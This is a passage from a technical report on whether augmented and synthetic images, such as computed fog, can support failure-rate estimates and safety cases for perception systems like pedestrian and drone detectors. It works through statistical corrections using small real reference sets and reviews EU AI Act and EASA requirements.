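| confidence on the original picture | 58% | 36% |

The corruptions clearly helped the ranking, but it also depended heavily on the classifier's confidence on the unaltered picture. These figures apply to mild conditions, in which the models still had an average accuracy of at least 40%. In the most extreme print conditions, the ranking was hardly better than chance. People have not yet checked whether the objects remain recognisable in the new photographs.

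Wei and colleagues separately predicted models' overall accuracy in mild real conditions, using a formula based on clean and synthetic results. The average error was about 3 percentage points for models from a group not used to fit the formula, but the fitting required real results from the other groups. Adding information on how individual predictions changed reduced the error for prints by about a third but did not help for screens.

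For the pedestrian detector, the developer could use computed fog to choose which street scenes to stage on a test track with real fog or a fog machine. This finds more failures for the same money. The failure rate on these scenes would be higher than the rate in use, so the developer would have to correct for the selection before reporting it as the rate in use.

### The circular problem

All these comparisons required real images of the condition, which are what a developer who turns to augmentation usually lacks. This is the circle that Kulynych and colleagues describe for training data. In symbols, augmentation has helped if

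$$L_Q(\theta_{\mathrm{aug}})<L_Q(\theta_{\mathrm{base}}),$$

where $\theta_{\mathrm{base}}$ and $\theta_{\mathrm{aug}}$ are the models trained without and with synthetic data, and $L_Q$ is the error on the target distribution $Q$. Estimating either side takes labelled examples from $Q$. Examples from the developer's existing data are no substitute if they differ systematically from $Q$.

Their example is a hospital that adds synthetic cases to its training data and finds that its model performs better on its own patients. At another hospital with different patients, the added cases may not help, or may make the model perform worse. The first hospital can't find out without data from the second.

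The problem is worse for testing, because no later step before release would reveal that the fog images were wrong. To find out whether computed fog is too easy, the developer has to compare the failure rate on it with the rate in real fog, but a developer who already knew the real rate precisely would not need computed fog to estimate it.

Kulynych and colleagues raise a related problem with synthetic records that organisations share in place of private ones. Synthetic data that matches real data on the statistics someone has checked may not match it on others. The debris images, for example, matched the real ones fairly well on misses but badly on false alarms.

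### What a small real reference set can settle

Checking a narrow claim takes fewer real images than a complete test, so using real images to check results on augmented ones is less circular than it looks. Kulynych and colleagues think hundreds of target examples may be enough for validation where training would take thousands. The number a tester needs depends on the claim.

Real sets are often smaller than that. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), a study of detection thresholds in bad weather, reports that the Foggy Driving set has only 101 images. Suppose the developer has 101 independent photographs of dense fog, and the pedestrian detector fails on 10% of a very large set of computed fog images.

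| Failures in 101 real photographs | 95% interval for the real rate | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 22% to 39% | the computed fog is much too easy |
| 10 | 5% to 17% | the rates may agree, or differ by several points |

With a small set of photographs, the developer can therefore detect a bad simulation but can confirm a good one only within a wide margin. If the real rate were 13%, the developer would need about 840 photographs for an 80% chance of distinguishing it from 10%.

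Comparing two detectors takes fewer images, because both can run on the same photographs and only those on which they disagree count. Suppose that, out of 100 photographs, only detector A succeeds on 15 and only detector B succeeds on 4. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. Similarly, in the drone study, 76 real images were enough to identify the best system but not to rank the rest.

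These calculations assume that the photographs are independent. A hundred frames from one foggy morning show the same fog, the same stretch of road and perhaps a dozen pedestrians, so the real uncertainty is much larger than calculated. The developer needs images from many mornings, even if that means only a few from each.

The developer also must not use the reference set to design the computed fog. If the developer adjusts the fog's density until the detector fails equally often on computed and real fog, the agreement on those photographs is no evidence that the computed fog is accurate. Checking its accuracy requires a second set of real photographs, taken on other days.

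Comparing results on augmented images with results on real photographs only validates the augmented images for the conditions in those photographs. If the results agree for dense fog by day, that doesn't show they will agree for dense fog at night. Statistical methods can combine a small set of real images with a large augmented set, but they can't replace the missing night photographs.

The result also applies only to the version of the detector that was tested. Suppose the developer next trains the detector on computed fog, and its failure rate on computed fog falls from 10% to 4%. Its failure rate in real fog might still be 10%, because the detector may have learned only the formula used to compute the fog. The developer has to test the new version on the real photographs again. After many such rounds, the developer will need new photographs, because choosing versions by their results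 on the same 101 images gradually fits the detector to those images.

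## Estimating failure rates from augmented tests

### Weighting conditions by their frequency

Suppose the pedestrian detector fails on 1% of clear-weather images and on 10% of images with computed fog. If 20% of the test images are foggy, the failure rate over the whole test is 2.8%. If fog makes up only 2% of deployment, the developer should give it that weight instead:

$$0.98\times1\%+0.02\times10\%=1.18\%.$$

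With $q_c$ for the share of combination $c$ in deployment and $\hat s_c$ for the failure rate measured on its augmented images, the weighted estimate is

$$\hat R=\sum_c q_c\,\hat s_c.$$

Weighting can correct the proportions of conditions in a test set, but it cannot correct for unrealistic images. If the detector fails on 25% of real foggy images, rather than the 10% measured on augmented ones, the true overall failure rate is 1.48%. The developer could not discover this by changing the weights, because every estimate would still use the incorrect 10%. A fog share of 5.3% would also give 1.48%, but the developer would have no reason to choose it.

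The weights are uncertain too. If fog makes up between 1% and 4% of deployment, the estimated failure rate is between 1.09% and 1.36%. A test report should therefore give the failure rate for each condition as well as the total, so that operators in foggier regions can recalculate the total.

Testing with a higher proportion of foggy images than occurs in use is still sensible. If 1,000 test images matched the deployment proportions, only 20 would show fog, and the standard error of the fog failure rate would be 6.7 percentage points. If 200 of the 1,000 showed fog, that standard error would fall to 2.1 points, while the standard error for clear weather would rise only from 0.32 to 0.35 points.

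### Counting independent tests

*A-BDD* makes 35 versions of each of 1,820 photographs, for a total of 63,700 images. The versions of a photograph are not independent tests, because they all show the same street and the same people. A pedestrian who is hard to see against a hedge in light rain is probably also hard to see in fog.

The intraclass correlation $\rho$ measures this dependence. It is the correlation between the detector's results on two versions of the same photograph. If each result has variance $\sigma^2$, the sum of $m$ results has variance $m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2$, compared with $m\sigma^2$ for independent images. The ratio of the two is the design effect,

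$$D=1+(m-1)\rho.$$

Dividing the number of images by $D$ gives the number of independent images that would be equally informative. The last column of the table shows the 95% margin of error for a measured failure rate of 10%.

| $\rho$ | Design effect | Effective number of images | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 63,700 | ±0.2 points |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 14,480 | ±0.5 points |
| 0.5 | 18 | 3,540 | ±1.0 points |
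| 1 | 35 | 1,820 | ±1.4 points |

Taking new photographs raises the effective number far more than making extra versions of existing ones, which soon add very little. The effective number can't exceed the number of base images divided by $\rho$, however many versions the developer makes. At $\rho=0.5$ that limit is 3,640, and ten versions of each photograph already give 3,310.

To find the design effect, the developer calculates a separate failure rate for each base image over its $m$ versions. If these rates have variance $V$ and the overall failure rate is $s$, then

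$$D=\frac{mV}{s(1-s)}.$$

With 35 versions of each base image, an overall failure rate of 10% and a standard deviation of 0.215 between the base images' failure rates, $D$ is 18. Another method is to redraw the base images at random thousands of times, keeping all the versions of each, and measure how much the failure rate varies. If many base images come from the same drive, the program should redraw whole drives instead.

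The margin of error doesn't include errors from unrealistic images, such as fog that is always too thin.

### When the detector never fails

A detector with failure rate $r$ passes $n$ independent tests in a row with probability $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a test without failures:

$$r=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

because $-\ln0.05\approx3$. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

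If the detector passed all 63,700 augmented images, the rule would give $3/63{,}700\approx0.005\%$, or one failure in about 21,000 images. Using the number of photographs instead would give $3/1{,}820\approx0.16\%$, or one in about 600. The design effect can't show which count to use, because $\rho$ can't be estimated when every result is the same.

The developer should use 1,820. That limit holds for any $\rho$, provided the photographs are independent random draws from the stock of base images. The rule gives an upper limit on the share of photographs in the stock for which at least one version would fail, and the average failure rate over all versions can't be higher than that share. The limit still applies only to computed weather.

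### Conditions that nobody tested

*Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) calls it inherently impossible to define an ODD so completely that it describes every situation a vehicle will meet. Some share $p$ of deployment therefore lies outside the test. If the failure rate in the tested conditions is $R_t$, the total rate $R$ satisfies

$$(1-p)\,R_t\;\le\;R\;\le\;(1-p)\,R_t+p.$$

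The lower limit assumes that the system never fails in the untested conditions, and the upper limit assumes that it always does. With $R_t=1.18\%$ and $p=1\%$, the total failure rate lies between 1.17% and 2.17%. With $p=5\%$, it lies between 1.12% and 6.12%, and most of the upper limit comes from the untested conditions. To claim a total below 1.5%, the developer would have to show that $p$ is below 0.32%, even if the fog images were perfect.

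Assuming that a system always fails in conditions the developer hasn't tested is pessimistic, but assuming a lower failure rate requires evidence about those conditions.

### Auditing the experts' list

The developer can estimate $p$ by comparing the experts' list with real driving. Coverage counts can't provide this estimate because they only compare the test set with the list. To audit the list, the developer randomly samples 300 drives from the kind of driving the system will do, spread over the whole year, and reviewers note anything that isn't on the list. This costs much less than a labelled test set because the reviewers don't need to draw bounding boxes.

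If none of the 300 drives contains an unlisted condition, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% for the share of drives that contain one. The same limit applies to the share of driving time if the drives are about equally long. If two of the drives contain an unlisted condition, the limit rises to 2.1%. The developer should then extend the list and audit it again with new drives, because the extended list is partly based on the old ones. Reaching the limit of 0.32% in the example would take about 925 drives with no unlisted conditions.

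This kind of audit fails if the drives aren't typical, for instance because engineers recorded them on weekdays near the office. It also depends on reviewers recognising unusual conditions. If the audit and the failure rate each have a 95% limit, the chance that both hold is only guaranteed to be at least 90%.

A different statistic helps when there is no finished list. The developer sorts the drives into categories, such as combinations of weather, light and type of road, and counts the categories that occur exactly once. With $f_1$ for that count and $t$ for the number of drives, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next drive belongs to a category not yet seen is

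$$\hat p=\frac{f_1}{t}.$$

*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) uses the term "missing probability mass" for the quantity it estimates. If one drive is set aside, its category is new to the remaining drives only if that category occurs exactly once in the whole sample. This is true of $f_1$ of the $t$ drives, so the estimate is $f_1/t$. If six categories occur once among 300 drives, the estimate is 2%.

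The estimate is easy to calculate but hard to turn into a useful limit. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), which applies the idea to kinds of failure instead of kinds of drive, gives an upper limit that holds with probability $1-\delta$:

$$\frac{f_1}{t}+(1+\sqrt2)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{t}}.$$

For 300 drives and $\delta=5\%$, the second term is 29 percentage points, so the limit is 31%. Reducing that term to 1 point would take about 255,000 drives. The limit also assumes that the tester picks the sample size in advance. A tester who recalculates it every month needs a wider margin to account for the repeated calculations.

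The audit of 300 drives gives a much tighter limit because the list is fixed beforehand, so each drive is a yes-or-no trial. The developer can therefore use Good–Turing on a first set of drives to judge whether the list needs more work, then audit the finished list with a second set.

Both methods depend on how finely the developer divides the conditions. Hardly any drive will look new if there are 12 broad conditions, but almost every drive will if there are thousands of narrow ones. *Blind-Spot Mass* treats this choice as a central step, and also counts conditions that have some examples in the data, but fewer than a chosen number.

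### Correcting the augmented rate with real images

Adding augmented images makes an estimate more precise but not more accurate. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) gives a worked example in which 17 of 500 road scenarios are near misses (3.4%, with a 95% interval from about 2.0% to 5.4%). In simulation, 1,415 of 50,000 scenarios are near misses (2.83%, with a standard error of only 0.07 percentage points). According to the paper, combining the two results requires a statistical model of the simulator's accuracy.

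Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, provides a correction without such a model. The developer tests the detector on $N$ scenes in computed fog. For a further $n$ scenes, the developer has both a real foggy photograph and a computed one. With $g$ for the result in computed fog and $Y$ for the result in real fog, each 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, the estimate is

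$$\hat r=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}g_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-g_i).$$

The first term is the ordinary augmented failure rate. The second is the average difference between real and computed fog on the pairs.

Suppose the detector fails on 10% of a large set of computed fog images, and the developer has 200 pairs:

| | Fails in computed fog | Passes in computed fog |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in real fog | 20 | 32 |
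| Passes in real fog | 4 | 144 |

On the pairs, the detector fails 26% of the time in real fog and 12% of the time in computed fog. Correcting for this 14-point difference gives an estimated failure rate of 24% in real fog. This is lower than the 26% from the photographs alone because the 200 scenes were slightly harder than average, as the results in computed fog show. With the weights from the first example, the total failure rate becomes $0.98\times1\%+0.02\times24\%=1.46\%$ instead of 1.18%.

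For yes-or-no results, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the exact variance. In the notation used here, with $s$ and $r$ for the true failure rates in computed and real fog and $d$ for the share of pairs with different results, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)=\frac{s(1-s)}{N}+\frac{d-(r-s)^2}{n}.$$

If the large set has an effective size of 3,540, the standard error is 2.9 points. The 200 photographs alone would give 3.1 points, so the large augmented set adds very little.

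A weight $\lambda$ on the computed results can improve this:

$$\hat r_\lambda=\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}g_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-\lambda g_i).$$

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that for any fixed $\lambda$ the estimate is right on average, even if the predictions are biased, and that a suitable $\lambda$ keeps its variance no higher than with the real data alone. In the example, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.65, which gives an estimate of 24.7% with a standard error of 2.7 points. This is as precise as an estimate from about 257 photographs without computed fog. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) warns that with $\lambda=1$ and poor predictions, the correction can make the estimate worse.

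### How much real testing the correction saves

The saving depends on the correlation between paired results. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that with the best weight, the variance is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1-\frac{N}{N+n}\,\rho^2\right)\mathrm{Var}(Y),$$

where $\rho$ is now the correlation between the real result and the simulated one. They measured how close a self-driving car came to other vehicles at intersections, using 138 real events, a reconstruction of each in a simulator, and 781 further simulated events. The correlation was 0.995, and the variance fell by 82.9%. Real testing alone would have needed 807 events for the same precision.

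They also measured how accurately a four-legged robot followed speed commands. The correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.07, and the variance hardly changed. They then trained a small model on 50 of the 200 pairs to predict the real result from the simulated one and the command, which raised the correlation to 0.62. According to their formula, 145 pairs would then give as precise an estimate as 200 real tests alone. But the 50 training pairs also required real tests, which brings the total to 195.

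Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested robot arms that pick up toy kitchen items. With 60 paired trials, they obtained these savings:

| Robot software and starting positions | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Single-task model | 0.72 | over 25% |
| General model, four positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
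| General model, three positions | −0.05 | none |

Leaving out the hardest starting position removed the benefit. The simulator could predict that this position was harder than the others, but it could not predict the smaller differences between the remaining trials.

A pedestrian detector is unlikely to reach a correlation of 0.995, because a miss is a yes-or-no event. If the detector fails in 25% of real fog images and 10% of computed ones, the correlation can't exceed 0.58, even if it also fails in real fog on every scene where it fails in computed fog. The variance could then fall by at most a third, however many augmented images the developer makes.

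Luo and colleagues base their confidence interval on a variance estimated from the data, and that estimate may be too small when there are few real tests. Badithela and colleagues use intervals with a guarantee that holds for any number of tests. They also ran a trial with two versions of a simulator, one standing in for the real world, and found signs that the intervals from Luo's method contained the true value less often as they added simulated results.

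### Choosing the paired scenes

The correction is valid only if the pairs come from the same distribution as the large augmented set. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which uses the method for robots that handle objects, draws all the scenes at random, then randomly picks some for real trials. Badithela and colleagues couldn't fully do this because their real trials used about 120 objects, while most of the additional simulated objects came from a separate public collection. Their guarantee therefore assumes that the two groups are alike.

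The developer of the pedestrian detector faces the same difficulty. Mannequins on a test track make pairing easy, but a track has no parked vans or shop windows. If computed fog is too easy for the detector mainly against cluttered backgrounds, a correction measured on the track will be too small.

Running real tests only on the scenes judged most likely to produce failures also biases the correction. In the screen experiment by Wei and colleagues, the pictures ranked as riskiest failed about 3.4 times as often as average. The developer can still favour such scenes, but must give every scene a known, nonzero probability of being chosen and weight each result by the inverse of that probability.

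For some conditions, such as dense fog at night, the developer may have no real images. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) proposes to estimate the gap between real and synthetic results from earlier tasks for which both exist. The method assumes that the new task is exchangeable with the earlier ones, so its gap is no more likely than any of theirs to be the largest. With 19 earlier tasks, the chance that the new gap is larger than all the others is then 1 in 20. The assumption is hard to defend for dense fog at night, because the reason a condition lacks real images may also make it harder for the vision system than the other conditions.

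### A sequential test with few real samples

In August 2026, *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?* presented a method for deciding whether a synthetic data set improves training, using as few real test samples as possible. The method compares a model trained on real data with one trained on both real and synthetic data. It runs both models on the same fresh real samples and, for each sample, subtracts the second model's loss from the first's.

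If the synthetic data had no effect, a difference of +0.3 should be as likely as −0.3. The program therefore flips the signs of the differences at random many times and counts how often the resulting average is at least as large as the observed one. If this happens in 9 of 999 rounds, the p-value is $(1+9)/(1+999)=1\%$.

An ordinary test of this kind needs a sample size fixed in advance. Adding samples after a disappointing result and retesting would raise the chance of a false success. The new method avoids this by treating each round as a bet. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each round by a factor that averages 1 if the synthetic data are useless. In that case, the chance that the stake ever reaches 10 is at most 10%, however long the test continues. When a batch of samples looks unpromising, the method abandons it and bets the remaining stake on a new batch.

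On a task of predicting radio signal maps, the method recognised 57 of 123 useful synthetic data sets after using 50 real maps. A simpler sequential test, which bets directly on the average difference, recognised four after using 400. But when the loss was an IoU, which lies between 0 and 1, the simpler test did slightly better. It recognised 95.7% after an average of 40 maps, compared with 92.5% for the first method. None of the experiments used camera images.

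The method evaluates training data, but its design also applies to test images. The developer can photograph pairs of scenes in real fog a few at a time, compare the detector's results in real and computed fog, and stop when there is enough evidence.

The original method assumes that useless synthetic data produce symmetric differences. With passes and failures, this follows automatically from equal failure rates, because a difference can only be −1, 0 or 1. The original method also assumes that synthetic data can't make a model worse, but computed fog can be too easy or too hard, so the developer has to test in both directions.

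In the table of 200 pairs, 32 scenes fail only in real fog and 4 only in computed fog. If the two kinds of fog were equally hard, a split this uneven would occur about two times in a million, so a sequential test would probably have stopped much earlier. A test that doesn't stop isn't evidence that the rates agree, because there may be too few pairs to show a difference. To estimate a failure rate, the developer still needs the size of the difference and its margin of error.

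### Overlap between training and testing

Sharing base images between training and testing makes the measured failure rate too low, because the detector may have memorised the scene. Such sharing happens easily with augmented data. If a developer makes 35 versions of every photograph and then puts a random 80% of the images in the training set, that set will contain other versions of practically every test image. The developer should divide the photographs first, preferably by whole drives, and alter them afterwards. Paired photographs of new scenes won't correct this error, because the detector hasn't memorised those scenes in either kind of fog.

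Training on the test transformation also makes the estimated failure rate too low, and leaving out that exact transformation isn't enough to prevent this. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained classifiers with different sets of image changes and tested them on motion blur, which none of the sets contained. Geometric changes reduced the error considerably, but colour changes didn't help. The training method overlaid several shifted copies of the same picture, which looks much like blur.

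They then trained with each of the 512 subsets of nine common image changes and tested on CIFAR-10 images with the 15 common corruptions. For each subset, they used a neural network's features to measure the distance between each corruption and the most similar training change. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between this distance and the error was above 0.6. A few similar training examples were enough to keep the error low. When they mixed impulse noise and motion blur in training, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained impulse noise.

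Mintun and colleagues also built a new set of corruptions that look unlike the usual ones. Training methods designed for robustness performed much worse on it, so part of their earlier success had come from using augmentations that resembled the test corruptions. Similarly, training a detector on fog generated by one program can prepare it for fog from another program but not for real fog.

Hammam and colleagues avoid this bias by testing on real images. A developer who both trains and tests on augmented images should at least generate the two sets with different kinds of programs. Testing the current version of the detector on pairs of real and computed images will reveal the remaining bias.

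A generator trained on the detector's own training photographs usually makes the estimated failure rate too low as well, since its pictures tend to resemble those photographs. DESIGNATE's generator had this overlap. The estimate can also be too high if the generator draws some objects badly. Training the generator on photographs from other drives removes the overlap but doesn't correct the badly drawn objects.

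### Tests that search for failures

Searching for failures makes the measured failure rate too high. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) place pictures of cars on photographs of roads and vary 14 settings, including the cars' positions, brightness and contrast. Their program keeps only the images the detector gets wrong, so the failure rate on the finished set is 100%. It also records the settings of each failure in a table, which it can use to choose settings likely to cause more failures.

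Even the failure rate over all the images the program tried would be too high, because the search mostly tries difficult settings. Choosing the settings uniformly at random avoids this bias, but gives the failure rate for a world in which all brightnesses and car positions are equally common.

The developer can remove the bias by weighting each result by $q(m)/a(m)$ if they know both the probability $a(m)$ that the program draws setting $m$ and the probability $q(m)$ of that setting in deployment. This works only if $a(m)$ is above zero wherever $q(m)$ is. A genetic search such as DESIGNATE's has no such probabilities, because each new image depends on the failures already found. Attaoui and colleagues therefore leave engineers to use their domain knowledge to judge how likely each failure situation is. The developer needs a separate random sample to estimate how often the detector fails.

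## What augmented tests can support in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in its ODD. The developer writes it, and a reviewer, such as an approval authority or an independent assessor, decides whether to accept it. If the developer of the pedestrian detector includes results on computed fog, the reviewer has to know what laws and standards require of such data and which claims the results can support.

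### Rules for test data

For road vehicles, ISO 21448 (2022) covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise without any fault, such as when a detector works as designed but misses a pedestrian in fog. According to *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024), the standard requires training, validation and test data to be a good approximation of the real world, but gives no practical guidance on how to collect such data. Rabe, in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, likewise finds that the standard lacks explicit support for managing data sets. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024 as a publicly available specification (PAS) rather than a full standard, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. Both documents are voluntary unless a law, an approval authority or a contract requires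 them.

The EU's AI Act is binding, and for high-risk systems the European Commission's *Article 10* (consolidated text of 27 July 2026) requires training, validation and test sets to be "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose and to have "the appropriate statistical properties". The sets must also take into account the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used. Developers have to state what they assume the data represent and identify any gaps that prevent compliance. Data sets may meet the requirements in combination, so a developer could argue that real clear-weather images and augmented foggy ones together are enough. But the article gives no method or threshold for showing that data are representative, and it doesn't mention augmented images.

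Article 10 doesn't apply directly to cars or drones. Motor vehicles, railways and unmanned aircraft are in Section B of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I*, where only a few other articles apply. Medical devices, for example, are in Section A, so Article 10 can apply to them directly from August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I and to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III.

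For Section B systems, each sector's laws are supposed to include corresponding requirements "in due course". *Article 109* requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts detailed rules for AI safety components in vehicles. A car maker therefore can't assume that Article 10 will apply to a pedestrian detector from August 2028. The omnibus also lets member states permit real-world tests of Section B systems, which could help a developer collect the missing real images.

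The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) definition of an ODD includes the "range and distribution" of each operating parameter and the dependencies between parameters (quoted in Rüter, Maienschein and colleagues, 2024, *Filling the Gaps*). By this definition, a list of weather conditions without frequencies is incomplete. EASA considers data complete if they sufficiently cover the whole ODD, but the definition doesn't quantify "sufficiently". Its guidance allows augmented or synthetic data to fill gaps in the real data.

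EASA counts an image as synthetic if it has gone through any processing step that the finished system doesn't include, so even a brightened photograph qualifies. It distinguishes three classes:

| Class | Method | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | basic transformations of real data | rotation, scaling, brightness, noise |
| 2 | more advanced transformations of real data | pasting a photographed person into another photograph |
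| 3 | fully or mostly synthetic data | images from a game engine |

Classes 1 and 2 are augmentation, and class 3 is simulation. The classes describe how an image was made, not how well it represents the ODD.

These documents are guidance. On 10 November 2025 (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025), EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add the framework to the rules for each area of aviation. Proposals aren't binding until the authorities adopt them.

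Neither Article 10 nor EASA's definition states how far test results may differ from results in use, so the developer has to propose and defend a margin.

### Claims, evidence and assumptions

The developer might use the same augmented images to support three claims about the pedestrian detector, each with its own assumption.

| Claim | Evidence from augmented images | Assumption | Further evidence needed |
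|---|---|---|---|
| The detector misses pedestrians at dusk in dense fog behind a dirty lens. | valid images on which it misses them | a real scene can cause the same failure | human review, then a photograph or track test of such a scene |
| It misses at most 5% of visible pedestrians down to a visibility of 100 m. | miss rates at several fog densities up to that limit | computed fog is as hard as real fog of the same visibility | measured visibility, and real images near the limit |
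| It fails on less than 2% of the images in the ODD. | failure rates for each combination of conditions | conditions, frequencies and difficulty all match deployment | driving records, paired real images and an audit of the condition list |

A single valid image can be enough to show that a detector has a weakness. If the developer wrongly assumes that an image is valid, they spend money repairing a weakness that never appears on the road. This mistake is usually tolerable, although retraining on unrealistic images could make the detector worse elsewhere. A search that finds no failures doesn't show that the detector has no weaknesses, because the images may have been too easy.

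The second claim requires the program's severity setting to match real conditions on the road. In the earlier fog calculation, the program that mixed finished pixel values was set to a visibility of 100 m, but it gave a pedestrian's dark coat more than twice the correct contrast. Real fog would leave that much contrast at a visibility of about 190 m. A developer who used that program and reported a pass "down to 100 m" would have tested this pedestrian at the contrast of much thinner fog.

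The developer also has to test milder fog, since a system can pass at the strongest setting and fail at a weaker one. The developer then has to confirm the result with real images taken near the limit. If the detector finds every pedestrian in 59 independent photographs taken at a visibility of 100 m, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. The same conclusion requires 93 photographs if there is one miss and 124 if there are two. The car must also detect when visibility falls below 100 m, because otherwise it can't stay within the limit.

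The third claim needs the most evidence from outside the augmented test. In the earlier example, the failure rate was 1.46% after correction with real images. An audit of 300 drives found no unlisted conditions, but up to about 1% of deployment could still lie outside the test. If the detector always failed there, the total would be 2.4%, so the developer couldn't claim a rate below 2%. If the audit had covered 925 drives and still found none, the upper figure would fall to about 1.8%, before allowing for sampling error in the other numbers. Adding more foggy images would hardly change this result, nor would meeting A-BDD's three pillars, which don't compare failure rates.

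Even a correct failure rate per image is not an accident rate. At 1.46%, the detector fails on about one image in 68. If these failures are isolated, it may find the pedestrian in the next image, a fraction of a second later, but if they come in runs, it may miss the same person for several seconds. Rüter and colleagues write that aircraft developers likewise have to translate the vision model's scores into measures for the whole aircraft. The safety case therefore has to explain how image failures lead to dangerous behaviour, which tests on single altered photographs can't show.

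### Stop signs and railway tracks

Sahu and Carlan borrow the idea from ordinary software testing that a good test can reveal a likely defect with reasonable effort. Their process starts with an existing test set and a measure of its quality, such as how many pairs of conditions it contains. If the measure is below its target, the developer adds images and runs the system on them. A drop in performance suggests that the new images are useful. The developer then repeats the process with another measure, because each measure reveals different defects.

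One study tried this approach on a program that recognises stop signs, using the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection with 43 kinds of sign. The benchmark did not include snow, so the researchers added it by augmentation. They also made adversarial changes, designed to fool the model, and synthetic images that produced new combinations of activity inside its neural network. The last safeguard was a runtime monitor that rejects images that cause unfamiliar activity in the network.

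| Test images | Errors without monitor | Errors on images the monitor accepted |
|---|---|---|
| original | 3.33% of stop signs missed | not reported |
| added snow | 32.6% of stop signs missed | 7.9% |
| adversarial changes | 25.8% false stop signs | 22.5% |
| new combinations of network activity | 98.3% of stop signs missed | not reported |

The snow result supports a claim of the first kind. It is a good reason to test the program in real snow, but it doesn't give the miss rate there. Sahu and Carlan don't report the snow's physical severity or a comparison with real snowy signs. The 98.3% figure is even harder to interpret, because an image that causes new activity in a network doesn't have to look like anything a camera would record.

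The 7.9% miss rate is much lower than 32.6%, but it excludes the signs that the monitor rejected. Suppose 1,000 snowy images show stop signs and the program misses 326. To bring the miss rate among the remaining images down to 7.9%, the monitor must reject at least 268 images, even if every one of them is a miss. In snow, the vehicle would get no usable answer for at least 27% of stop signs, and possibly for many more. Whether that is safe depends on what the vehicle does without an answer. Sahu and Carlan suggest treating the failures that get past the monitor as a measure of the remaining risk, but a reviewer also needs to know the share of rejected images.

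In the second case, the model marks railway tracks and their surroundings in pictures taken from trains and trams. Its test set contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, a coverage of 99.71%. The weather labels included sun, rain and cloud but not fog, so leaving out fog didn't lower the coverage. After Sahu and Carlan added fog to all 1,000 test images, the model's mean IoU fell from 57.68% to 43.87%.

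The drop doesn't show how much of the track the model stopped detecting, because the labels also include sky, vegetation and other categories. Random noise reduced the score much further, from 57.89% to less than 5%. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, presumably on a scale where white is 1, or about 25 of the 255 pixel levels. Before treating this as a failure within the ODD, the developer would have to measure whether the train's camera ever produces that much noise.

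Sahu and Carlan augmented existing images because they had few resources, and they recommend collecting new data in a real project. They leave open whether synthesised test data could replace collected data.

### Detecting people from the air

Rüter and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center studied a detector that checks whether people are standing on a drone's landing site. They had 2,900 real images taken at altitudes between 4 and 103 m, nearly all of grassy ground. To imitate a gap in the ODD, they trained the detector only on images from below 70 m and kept 588 images from above 70 m for testing.

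They then filled the gap using each of EASA's classes in turn. For class 1, they shrank low-altitude photographs until the people were the size expected from above 70 m, and combined pieces of several photographs into one image. For class 2, they cut out 52 people and pasted them onto other aerial photographs. For class 3, they placed virtual people in a game engine. The table gives the average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, over three training runs. The ranges cover five amounts of added images.

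| Added training images | Real images above 70 m | Real images below 70 m |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| class 1 | 0.38 to 0.44 | 0.56 to 0.58 |
| class 2 | 0.24 to 0.29 | 0.54 to 0.56 |
| class 3 | 0.25 to 0.28 | 0.53 to 0.57 |

All three classes put images of the missing altitudes into the training set, so all three would score the same on a count of covered altitudes. Only class 1 clearly improved the detector, and even then the detector's best score was well below its score at lower altitudes. Covering a condition with synthetic data is therefore weak evidence that the system performs well under that condition.

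The ranking of the classes also depended on the test set. When Rüter and colleagues trained the detector on synthetic images alone and tested it on 60 images from Heridal, another collection of aerial photographs, class 1 scored 0.15, class 2 scored 0.30 and class 3 scored 0.26. They suggest that class 1 had done well at first because its images showed the same park as the earlier test images, with people in similar places. Class 2's score on Heridal may be too high, since some of its backgrounds came from that collection.

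This study concerns training, and it measured the improvement on real images. It doesn't show whether a developer without those 588 images could have tested the detector on synthetic ones instead. Rüter and colleagues could have checked this by running the original detector on their synthetic high-altitude images to see whether it also scored about 0.27, but their paper doesn't report that test.

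### Gaps in the data and gaps in performance

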